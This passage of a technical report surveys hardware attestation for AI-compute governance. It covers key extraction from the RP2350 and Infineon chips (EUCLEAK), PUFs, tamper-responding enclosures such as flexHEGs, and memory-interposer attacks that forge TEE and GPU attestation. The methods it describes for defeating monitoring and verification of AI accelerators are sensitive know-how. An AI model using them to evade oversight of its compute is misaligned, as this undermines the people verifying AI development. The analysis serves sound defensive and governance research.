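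The attack by Zonenberg's team at IOActive was the only one that read the data directly from the silicon. The team used a focused ion beam machine, which scans a chip with charged particles, to distinguish programmed antifuses from blank ones. IOActive (2025) estimates that an attacker with the right equipment could extract the contents in days. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but laboratories rent out time on theirs. The process involves opening the chip's package and, according to Raspberry Pi, carries a moderate chance of destroying the die before the attacker has read it.

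Antifuses on the RP2350 come in pairs, and the published imaging method shows only whether at least one of the pair is programmed. If a key bit is paired with a blank antifuse, the image reveals the bit. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends pairing each bit with its opposite, so that a 1 is stored as (1, 0) and a 0 as (0, 1). Both pairs look the same in the image, but storing a key this way takes twice the space.

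A more laborious version of the attack might separate the two antifuses. To counter this, Raspberry Pi suggests storing a much larger block of paired data and hashing it to obtain the key. The attacker would then have to read far more bits, and a single mistake would give a completely different hash. Neither measure makes extraction impossible. Raspberry Pi also tells customers to give every device its own key so that one extraction compromises only one device.

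### The revised chip

Raspberry Pi released the A4 revision about a year after the original. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the company changed only the chip's wiring layers, which was enough to replace the read-only start-up code and repair the circuit around the antifuse memory. The company did not change the antifuses, so IOActive's method still applies.

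The repairs did not help chips already in use, because their start-up code is read-only. By then, Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million boards in its Pico 2 line. Owners of the original chip could block two of the attacks by permanently switching off certain features, in one case losing the ability to update the device over USB.

In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team at a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, recovered a secret from an RP2350 A4 chip with its voltage detectors at maximum sensitivity. The team used laser pulses to restore debugging, which the chip's owner had permanently disabled. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reports that the attack needed destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

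The stored setting that disables debugging is well protected because the chip keeps eight copies and takes a vote among them. But trusted software can override that setting through an ordinary register, and the attack needed to change only two bits there. Firmware also had to reapply the lock on the secret after each start, and the team stopped the chip before that happened. A designer who wants a permanent restriction has to protect every circuit that can override it as carefully as the setting itself.

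The revision did not necessarily make extraction 250 times harder, even though the figures are €1,000 for the original chip and $250,000 for A4. Ledger used a well-equipped laboratory it already had, and nobody has shown how cheaply a patient amateur could get the same result. Most of the $250,000 is also a one-off cost, F in the earlier formula. An operator who spread the $250,000 over 1,000 chips would spend $250 on each, plus the labour and the losses from preparing every chip.

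### A countermeasure that lasted longer

Raspberry Pi's second challenge, which opened in July 2025, targeted leakage from the code the chip uses to decrypt firmware with AES, a standard encryption method. The code splits each sensitive value into random parts, such as x = a XOR b XOR c, where XOR combines values bit by bit, so it never handles the key in one piece. Someone who learns only a and b still knows nothing about x. The code also shuffles the order of its operations.

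Nobody had won after almost six months. Raspberry Pi made the contest easier by removing the shuffling and relying on the splitting alone, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). Its own tests had found a signal that distinguished a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but nothing that substantially narrowed the search for a real key. The unclaimed $20,000 prize is modest evidence of strength, because such an attack takes a lot of skilled labour.

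Hiding real operations among fake ones seems to be a weaker defence. Espressif's ESP32-C5 chip inserts dummy encryption steps to confuse anyone measuring its power use. In April 2026, the company's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Pseudo-Round Mechanism of XTS-AES Using CPA Attack* reported that a researcher could bypass this protection because the transitions between dummy and real steps had a recognisable power signature.

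### EUCLEAK: fourteen years in a certified chip

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, published an attack that extracts ECDSA keys from the secure element in the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. A secure element is designed specifically to protect secrets, so it should protect keys much better than the RP2350, a general-purpose chip that is also meant to protect keys.

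The weakness was in the division by k, which a chip performs in ECDSA by calculating the inverse of k. Infineon's software calculated the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which works by repeated division. The algorithm's duration and pattern of steps depend on the number being inverted, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed that pattern.

Infineon's software masked k by multiplying it by a random number m before the inversion. It then multiplied the result by m to get 1/k, since 1/k = m × 1/(m k). An attacker who watched the inversion could therefore learn only m k. But m was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Infineon fixed this by making m as long as k, which leaves far too many values to try.

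The attack requires a few minutes of physical access, plus the time to open the casing. NinjaLab's 2021 attack on a different secure element, in Google's Titan security key, required about ten hours of access. Roche's measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000, which was probably unnecessary. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and he expected further engineering to cut it to less than one. He did not need to open the chip's package, and a YubiKey still worked after he cut open its plastic case.

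The research took two years, with long interruptions. Roche first practised on a smart card with a similar Infineon chip, whose private keys he could choose. The card could also verify signatures. Verification involves no secrets, so Infineon had left the inversion it uses unmasked, and Roche studied that version to learn how the masked one worked. An accelerator's operator might find a similar shortcut if the maker protects signing but not verification.

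Roche demonstrated the full attack on the smart card and the YubiKey 5Ci. He observed the same leakage on a newer Infineon security chip and strong signs of it on an Infineon TPM, and suspected that every Infineon security chip running the company's library was vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this while it developed the fix. GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, which companies use to guard their servers' keys.

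Most owners could not install the fix. Yubico switched to its own cryptographic library in May 2024, but customers cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so only newly made ones have the fix. Roche expected most of the other affected chips to stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them. He still recommended using a vulnerable YubiKey rather than no such device, because its main purpose is to stop remote attackers who trick people into giving up their passwords.

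Some login devices include a counter in each signed message, so a website can detect a clone when the counter repeats or goes backwards. This works because the honest owner keeps using the original. It does little against an operator who clones its own accelerator, because the operator can keep the original from signing, as in the location fraud described earlier.

### What the evaluations had tested

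Between 2010 and 2024, the affected Infineon chips went through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory examines a product and a government body issues the certificate. The scheme grades resistance to attack from 1 to 5. The TPMs were evaluated at level 4 and the other chips at level 5, the highest.

Leakage was within the scope of these tests. Slides from a talk by Roche list side channels, fault injection and invasive attacks among the threats that level 5 is meant to cover. The laboratories also have access to the source code, which Roche lacked, so they could have seen both the variable-time inversion and the short mask.

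They may have missed it because experts thought the method was safe. As far as Roche knew, nobody had published a side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm. He quotes a 2020 paper that described it as "considered safe in this context", while noting that its resistance remained an open question. An evaluator working through known attacks has little reason to spend weeks on a step that researchers consider secure.

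Eighty evaluations also provided much less assurance than 80 independent ones would have. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.95<sup>80</sup>, or about 1.7%. But the evaluations were far from independent, because many covered new versions of the same chip with much the same library, and evaluators with similar training would tend to overlook the same things. Once Roche understood EUCLEAK, he could attack any device that had the flaw.

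A level 5 certificate is still evidence that specialists tried the attacks they knew about and failed. No comparable evidence is public for the H100's identity key. A treaty body could reasonably require such a certificate, but it should also plan for a flaw that affects every certified chip at once.

### What carries over to an AI accelerator

Mistakes in arithmetic carry over almost completely to AI accelerators, because they don't depend on transistor size. Roche suspected a library that Infineon used on four generations of chips, made on 90- to 28-nanometre processes. An accelerator that signs its reports with ECDSA has to protect k in the same way, however advanced its manufacturing.

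The H100's start-up process is also similar in design to the RP2350's, as its security processors rely on read-only code, fuses and a way to disable debugging. NVIDIA has more money to spend on countermeasures against faults, but Raspberry Pi learned how well its countermeasures worked by paying outsiders to attack them. NVIDIA has not published a comparable test of its identity key.

Measuring leakage should be harder on an accelerator. A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors and draws hundreds of watts, so the faint signal from one small processor could be lost in the noise. But attackers have overcome similar obstacles. Maurine and Cozzi, of the French laboratory LIRMM, recovered an AES key from the cryptographic processor of a smartphone, whose main chip is also large and complicated. An operator can also make the measurement easier by leaving the rest of the GPU idle and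 requesting as many signed reports as it likes.

Direct reading is the attack least clearly applicable to AI accelerators. IOActive demonstrated its method on a 40-nanometre memory, and the features of a leading accelerator are much smaller. The team expects the method to work on antifuses broadly, but had not tried it on other designs or processes when Raspberry Pi announced the results. Antifuses do exist for advanced chips, and Synopsys' *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* advertises a version for 7 nanometres and below. But NVIDIA describes its key storage only as fuses, so outsiders can't be sure that the result is relevant to its GPUs.

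A large operator would care more about whether the chip survives key extraction than about the price of the equipment. If the verifier tracks individual chips, an operator gains little by destroying an accelerator to get its key, since it loses the accelerator it wanted to hide. Exploiting a leak like EUCLEAK leaves the chip working. If handling and measuring each accelerator took an hour, one technician could copy 1,000 keys in 25 forty-hour weeks, and the operator could then use all 1,000 accelerators without declaring it.

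Accelerator makers could move the signing key into a separate, certified secure element. They would get a simpler chip that specialists have examined closely, and could replace it without redesigning the GPU. But a secure element cannot observe the GPU's internal state and signs whatever measurements arrive over the wires between them. An operator could tamper with those wires, or move the secure element to another board, without extracting the key. To prevent that, the maker would have to protect the connection as well as the key.

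## Keys that vanish when the hardware is opened: physical unclonable functions and protective enclosures

Fuses, antifuses and flash memory hold a key while the power is off, so an attacker can spend months trying to read the key from an unpowered chip. Designers have two main ways to avoid this. They can have the chip recalculate the key at every start-up from tiny irregularities in its hardware instead of storing it, or they can seal the electronics in an enclosure that erases the key when somebody breaks in. Some recent designs derive the key from the enclosure itself, so that drilling a hole in it changes the key.

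### A key from manufacturing flaws

No two chips are exactly alike, even if they come from the same slice of silicon. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure that turns these random differences into a string of bits. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. When the power comes on, a slight imbalance in each SRAM cell makes it settle on 0 or 1, and most cells settle on the same value nearly every time. The manufacturer doesn't choose the pattern and can't practically copy it onto another chip. (Software can also measure differences between GPUs, but as a way to recognise a chip rather than as a secret key.)

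"Nearly every time" isn't good enough for cryptography, because one wrong bit gives a completely different key. The chip has to correct the errors without storing the right answer. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, compare several methods. In simplified form, the one called a fuzzy extractor works like this:

1. At the factory, the chip reads its PUF, often several times to average out the noise, and gets a response X. Engineers call this step enrolment.
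2. The chip picks a random codeword C from an error-correcting code and stores W = X XOR C. This W is the helper data, and it doesn't need to be secret.
3. At each start-up, the chip takes a new, noisy reading X′ and computes X′ XOR W. The result is C with a few wrong bits.
4. The chip corrects those bits to recover C, then computes C XOR W to recover X.
5. The chip hashes X to get the key.

The simplest error-correcting code repeats every bit three times, so each block of a codeword is either 000 or 111. Here is an example with nine PUF cells, two of which give the wrong value at start-up:

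| Value | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at the factory, X | 101 | 100 | 011 |
| Random codeword, C | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| Helper data, W = X XOR C | 010 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy response at start-up, X′ | 111 | 100 | 010 |
| X′ XOR W | 101 | 000 | 110 |
| After a majority vote in each block | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| XOR with W, which gives X again | 101 | 100 | 011 |

Someone who reads W learns something about X, but not enough to recover the key. From the 010 in block 1, they can tell that that block's response was either 010 or 101. Each block therefore keeps one secret bit out of three, and a 128-bit key would need at least 384 cells. The hash condenses the partly exposed response into a shorter key.

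This code is too weak for real use. If each cell had a 5% chance of a wrong reading, a block would fail about 0.7% of the time, and at least one of 128 blocks would fail in about 61% of start-ups. Real designs use stronger codes. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) gives typical targets of less than one failure in a million or even a billion.

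### What a PUF does not protect

A PUF protects a key well against someone who reads the chip with the power off. The ion-beam imaging used on the RP2350's antifuses would reveal the PUF's helper data but no key.

However, the key has to exist while the chip uses it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the key then travels along wires and sits in registers, where an attacker could read it with microscopic probes or a laser. A PUF wouldn't have prevented EUCLEAK, because that attack measured the signing calculation and didn't read the key from storage.

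Some PUFs can produce a different response to each of a huge number of inputs, so a chip need not expose the same secret repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne note that this doesn't help a chip that must decrypt the same stored data at every start-up, because it needs the same key each time. It doesn't help with a device identity key either, because the verifier expects the same public key for years.

Attackers can also model PUFs that have many responses. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a chain of switches set by the input. The number of possible inputs is very large, but the responses depend on a modest number of small delays. An attacker who collects enough inputs and responses can estimate those delays and predict the PUF's other responses. An SRAM PUF avoids this problem if the chip never reveals its one response.

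Ageing is a slower threat, because transistors change over years of use. The error correction needs enough margin to handle the resulting drift in the response for the whole life of the chip. If the response drifts too far, the chip loses its key even though nobody has tampered with it.

SRAM PUFs also do not protect the rest of the chip against tampering, as O'Gara and colleagues stress. An operator could therefore still falsify the measurements that the key signs.

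### The hardware security module

Hardware security modules are the most mature example of tamper-responding hardware. They are small computers in protective enclosures that sign and decrypt on request, and banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in them. In November 1998, a module that IBM had introduced in August 1997 became the first product to pass Level 4, the highest grade in the US government's FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic equipment.

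In the classic design, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuit board, and a sensor continuously measures an electrical property of the mesh, such as its resistance. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes the reading. If the reading passes a threshold, the module erases its keys. The keys are stored in memory that needs battery power to keep its contents, so removing the battery erases them too. As Maringer and Hiller explain, the protection has to work without interruption from the moment the module leaves a trusted factory, including in warehouses and trucks.

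According to IBM, if its certificate ties a key to particular software on an untampered card, a signature made with that key proves that either that software on that card made the signature or the software disclosed the key. The enclosure is supposed to rule out physical extraction.

The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, separates the top two levels as follows, according to AMD's *Physical Security*:

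| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper detection and response | At openings and entry points | Over the entire enclosure |
| Abnormal temperature or voltage | Built-in protection, or tests showing that the module stays secure | Built-in protection |
| Deliberately induced faults | No specific mechanism | Specific protection |

Both levels require the module to erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering. Utimaco, which makes these modules, describes Level 4 in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* as the only level designed for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. An accelerator is in such a place when its own operator is the suspected attacker.

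Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at that level on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. They think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the attacker's cost for each additional device (c in the earlier formula).

NIST's *Certificate #4558* lists IBM's 4770 module at Level 4 under the previous version of the standard, with an expiry date of 21 September 2026. The module is a plug-in card, like some accelerators, but it does far less computation and gives off far less heat, so the technology is still far from use in an accelerator.

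### An enclosure that supplies the key

Batteries shorten a module's life and complicate shipping. German researchers have developed an enclosure that works without a battery because its wrapping is a PUF. Garb and colleagues describe a flexible envelope, 18.5 by 9 centimetres, that wraps around a circuit board. It contains two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each a tenth of a millimetre wide. Each crossing between the layers forms a small capacitor whose exact capacitance depends on chance variations in manufacturing. A circuit inside the envelope compares these values to produce 128 readings in about 50 milliseconds.

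The device turns the readings into a key and uses it to decrypt its other keys, which could include an attestation key. If decryption fails, the device raises an alarm and erases its secrets. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys at least two electrodes. Maringer and Hiller calculate that this ruins 23 of the 128 readings, or 18%.

Error correction treats changes caused by an attack the same way as changes caused by temperature. The researchers divide the range of possible readings into intervals 500 units wide. Warming the enclosure from 20 °C to 60 °C shifted most readings by up to 700 units and some by up to 1,500, enough to cross several intervals. The code must correct these shifts or the device will fail on a hot day. But a code that can correct them might also correct the changes caused by drilling into the enclosure, which would give the attacker the key.

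Garb and colleagues used a wiretap code, which mixes random data into a message so that a receiver with a good connection can decode it but an eavesdropper with a slightly worse one learns almost nothing. An intact enclosure acts as the good connection and a drilled one as the worse connection. In simulations based on measurements of real enclosures, a 306-bit secret provided 100 bits of security, so an attacker would need about 2<sup>100</sup> guesses.

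Maringer and Hiller later calculated how many readings an enclosure would need for 128-bit security, the usual minimum for new cryptographic systems. In a practical scenario with eight possible values per reading, they proved that any code would need at least 459 readings, more than three times the number in the envelope. They also showed that 1,400 would be enough, even if an attacker had perfect measuring equipment and destroyed 36% of the readings to connect it. Older schemes with fewer readings must either fall short of 128-bit security or leak information through their helper data. Garb and colleagues worry less about such leaks because the helper data is inside the enclosure and hard to reach.

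Another weakness is that lasers can make holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, which might miss the electrodes. Garb and colleagues rely partly on the casing's thickness to stop probing through such holes. The thinnest commercial probes have tips only 3.3 to 5 millimetres long, with a wider shaft behind them, so a thick casing can keep the tip from reaching the electronics.

The enclosure also has to protect the key after start-up, when it is in memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the sensing circuit then switch to monitoring for intrusions and delete the key if it detects one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that active sensing can respond in roughly a millisecond, while deriving a PUF key might take seconds.

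Garb and colleagues' design lets the owner re-enrol the device, for instance after transport. In AI governance, this feature would need strict control, because an operator who could open the enclosure, alter the accelerator, close it and re-enrol it would have a working device with a hidden modification. A verifier should therefore treat any re-enrolled accelerator as a new one that needs inspection and a new certificate.

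### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

The best-known proposal for accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested an active mesh, like those in FIPS 140 modules, that would disable the chip after tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea, partly to support agreements between states. Its proposed enclosure holds an accelerator and a "guarantee processor", a small computer that monitors how the accelerator is used and signs claims about it. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure erases the signing key and can also destroy the accelerator. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

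Cooling may be the hardest part of designing an enclosure. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to cross the security boundary. Petrie and Aarne consider either placing a very thin, heat-conducting barrier between the chip and its cooler or enclosing both. If the enclosure surrounds both, air cooling requires holes, which designers could fill with metal foam to block any straight path inside. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

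Temperature changes would be a particular problem for an enclosure that supplies the key. It has to produce the same key whether the accelerator has been off all night or is restarting straight after a heavy job, when it may be much hotter.

Cables also have to cross the boundary, and the operator can tap them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, or the equivalent in energy or board space. If the boundary left the GPU's memory outside, encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11%. Encryption also wouldn't hide timing or power use, which Maringer and Hiller warn could leak through cables that pass through the foil.

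A larger enclosure, around a server tray or a whole rack, avoids some of these problems. It needs less adaptation to each type of chip, and more of the traffic stays inside. But a single breach exposes many accelerators, and repairs are difficult because, for security, nobody should reopen the enclosure after the maker has sealed it. If a rack has 72 accelerators and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that none fails is about 2.5%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. This is simpler when all the accelerators connect through central switches than in Google's grid layouts, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

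O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a tiny false-alarm rate per chip could interrupt training in a cluster of thousands. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in a hundred years, an operator with 10,000 of them would have about two a week. Key derivation can also fail. At one failure per million start-ups, restarting 10,000 accelerators every day would cause about four failures a year.

Designers must also consider the joints between chips inside the accelerator. A modern accelerator combines separate processor and memory chips on a base called an interposer. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might take these parts apart and reassemble them without breaching any single chip. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. One countermeasure is pairing, in which each part checks the identity of the others and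 stops working if one has been replaced. An enclosure around the whole package would also protect the joints, but only once it is sealed.

Nobody has published a firm price for the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might agree to pay an extra 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. The enclosure could cost more than that.

The proposals were still far from deployment in 2026. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classed them as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but this would test the monitoring rather than the enclosure. They estimate that new chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in frontier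 AI development. Adding enclosures to existing accelerators would be quicker, but would give an attacker more chances to separate the enclosure from the accelerator.

### Tamper evidence or tamper response

These difficulties have led some researchers to ask whether accelerators need to respond to tampering at all. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that somebody opened it, so it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of the loss of an accelerator.

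Ansari defends this approach by comparing it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically probe thousands of chips one by one, and rates on-site inspection as usable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leaves.

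Inspectors can usually detect large-scale cheating by examining only a random sample of enclosures. If an operator has opened 100 of its 10,000 accelerators and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%. That chance rises to 22% if the inspector recognises only half of the opened enclosures. But if the operator has opened just one accelerator, the inspector will probably miss it, and one key is enough to fool a verifier that doesn't track individual chips.

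Inspection has other weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, and a speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) argued that tamper-evident enclosures have limits when attackers have unlimited time with the hardware. An attack like EUCLEAK might leave no marks on the chip, so the enclosure would have to keep measurement equipment away from it. Under export controls, the buyer's government may not let inspectors in, and smuggled accelerators will not be at the sites inspectors visit.

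The case for tamper response is strongest when the verifier needs a promise about the future. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what accelerators have done, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number unnoticed. But a state that promises its accelerators will never run certain work could later break the promise openly. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator before anybody could remove the controls. Designers have several possible responses:

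| Response | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the signing key | The accelerator can't sign new reports | It can still compute |
| Release stored charge into the chip | Excess voltage destroys circuits | Needs large capacitors in the enclosure |
| Program antifuses throughout the chip | The chip stops working permanently | The maker must design them into the chip |
| Ignite nanothermite, a reactive powder, on the chip | Heat destroys circuits | Experimental |

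Petrie and Aarne doubt that encrypting the accelerator's firmware with a key from the enclosure would stop a capable state. A breach would leave the firmware unreadable, which seems like a gentler way to disable the accelerator. But the state would need only one readable copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, to restart every accelerator it had opened.

If the aim is only to protect attestation, erasing the key is probably better than destroying the accelerator. A false alarm costs much less, and the verifier can detect trouble remotely because the accelerator stops signing. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any that stop. The operator could blame a hardware fault, and with thousands of accelerators that would sometimes be true. An inspector would therefore still need to examine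 the accelerators that stopped signalling, but could concentrate on a few dozen enclosures instead of sampling the whole data centre.

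## What the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed about attestation

An enclosure around an accelerator would leave the rest of the server exposed, including the memory modules beside the main processor. These modules hold most of a running program's data, and the operator can reach their connections by opening the case. Server processors with a TEE therefore encrypt what they write to memory. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that defeated this protection by placing interposers, which were cheap circuit boards, between the processor and a memory module.

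The attacks affect Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect part of a program, and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on this kind of processor protection because the GPU's driver runs on the main processor.

| Attack | Memory type | Affected products | Equipment cost | Main result for attestation |
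|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | False SEV-SNP reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Stolen Intel keys that can sign any SGX or TDX report |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | False TDX reports signed with a genuine key |

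DDR5 is the newer type of memory, found in current cloud servers. All four attacks need physical access to the server, and TEE.fail and DDRop also need control of its system software, both of which an operator has.

### Encryption that repeats itself

Memory encryption has to keep pace with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic per second. According to Keysight (2025), that is why processor makers chose a method whose output depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

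C = E(K, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. An attacker who can't decrypt the value can still see when it repeats. The attacker can also build a dictionary of known values and their encrypted forms, then use it to look up secrets.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used such a dictionary to extract an SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer can be made from second-hand electronics. The attack worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, which left open the possibility that newer servers were safe.

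That hope ended within a few weeks, when the same universities announced TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, in late October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000. The researchers extracted a key that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. With it, they could certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any SGX or TDX report, on any computer, with no TEE running.

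The theft exploited the same ECDSA weakness as EUCLEAK. Repeated values in memory revealed the one-time number k during a single signing operation.

The server was fully patched, and Intel's attestation system gave it the status "UpToDate". A verifier can use that status to check which security updates a machine has, but no update can stop this attack. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level instructions that a maker can revise after sale.

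On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, and AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. Neither protected the keys, because constant-time code can still write recognisable values to memory, and the interposer reads them from the wires, bypassing the host's software.

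The missing guarantee is encryption that hides repetition. One way to provide it is to include a counter that changes with every write:

C = E(K, address, counter, data)

The processor needs the counter again to decrypt the data, so it has to store one for every block of memory. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, the counters would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 128 gigabytes for a terabyte. Intel's older SGX for desktop computers varied its encryption with each write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up this variation when it extended SGX to a terabyte on servers. According to Sakurai, Intel discontinued the desktop version partly for performance reasons.

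### Old data that still decrypts

Memory encryption on these servers also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the data the processor reads is the data it last wrote. An attacker can exploit this without learning any key.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, made two memory addresses point to the same physical location. The attackers could then read and change SGX-protected memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an attack the team published in 2024, but the hardware was still vulnerable. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could stop the new attack.

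DDR5 uses a different command format, which blocks Battering RAM's method. DDRop gets around this by making the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting the loss. If the processor replaces a 3 with a 7 and the memory discards the write, the processor later reads the old 3, which still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that an attacker can install the interposer in minutes and then run the attack entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

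On TDX, the team used dropped writes to change a virtual machine's launch measurement, the record of what software it started with. They started a machine with software they chose, replaced its measurement with that of an approved machine and requested a report. TDX returned a valid report with the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system and says earlier attacks had only read data from one.

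The researchers also read another virtual machine's private memory and switched it into a debugging mode that exposed its contents. These attacks worked only under TDX's default setting. An optional setting called cryptographic integrity stores a check value with each block:

tag = MAC(K, address, data)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value, or tag, that only someone with the key K can compute. It prevents an attacker's virtual machine from tampering with another machine that uses a different key. But it doesn't prevent the false measurement, because the attacker is changing their own machine, and the old data comes with its old tag, which still matches.

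This is a problem for AI governance because the stronger setting doesn't stop an operator from misdescribing its own machine, which is what a regulator fears. The setting does help with a cloud customer's main fear, that somebody will interfere with its virtual machine. The cost of interposers would hardly deter a large operator. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, and an interposer for each would cost about $199,000 in parts, plus labour.

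To provide freshness, the processor could include the write counter in the tag and prevent anybody from turning the counter back. It can't keep billions of counters on the chip, so designers arrange them in a tree. Each record of counters has its own counter one level up, and only the top of the tree needs to stay on the chip. If each record covers eight items, a tree for 512 megabytes has eight levels and a tree for a terabyte has twelve. The records take up about a seventh as much space as the data (1/8 + 1/64 + …), not counting the tags. In the worst case, the processor must check every level before using a value from memory, although it can save time by keeping recently used records on the chip. The same counters could also hide repetition.

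Freshness would not stop every false report. XCA's *Mior* (2026), one of a series of attacks on AMD processors, needs no interposer. Malicious host software redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control, so the start-up checks pass but critical memory protections are never in place. The attacker can then forge valid SEV-SNP reports.

### A GPU report from another computer

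TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues ran two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, with no TEE protection. As proof of a protected GPU, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, and the report passed verification.

Because the GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, the verifier relies on the software inside that machine to request a report from the right GPU. The processor's attestation is supposed to show that this software can be trusted. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can substitute any software, including software that fetches a GPU report from any source.

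Intel's TDX Connect extends a TDX virtual machine's protection to devices such as GPUs, and Intel (2026) advertises it as "end-to-end protection" for AI workloads. The direct link should make it harder to pass off a GPU in another computer as the local one, as long as the verifier can trust the processor's report. But someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a report about the link too. The GPU could instead sign the identity of the processor it is connected to. This would stop an attacker from using a report from a GPU in another computer, but an operator with a stolen processor key and a real GPU in the same server could still pass verification.

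Several schemes tie the processor's report to a known machine or owner, and Sakurai compares their costs:

- AMD can issue a cloud provider with a signing key that identifies the provider, but only for SEV-SNP.
- Intel lets a platform's owner sign a certificate for each machine, but only for SGX and TDX.
- One scheme has a TPM vouch for the machine's location, which takes about 300 milliseconds with a software TPM and 550 with a physical one, compared with about 5 for Sakurai's own check.
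- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Adding a machine can require members to witness it in person, and they must approve it by majority vote.

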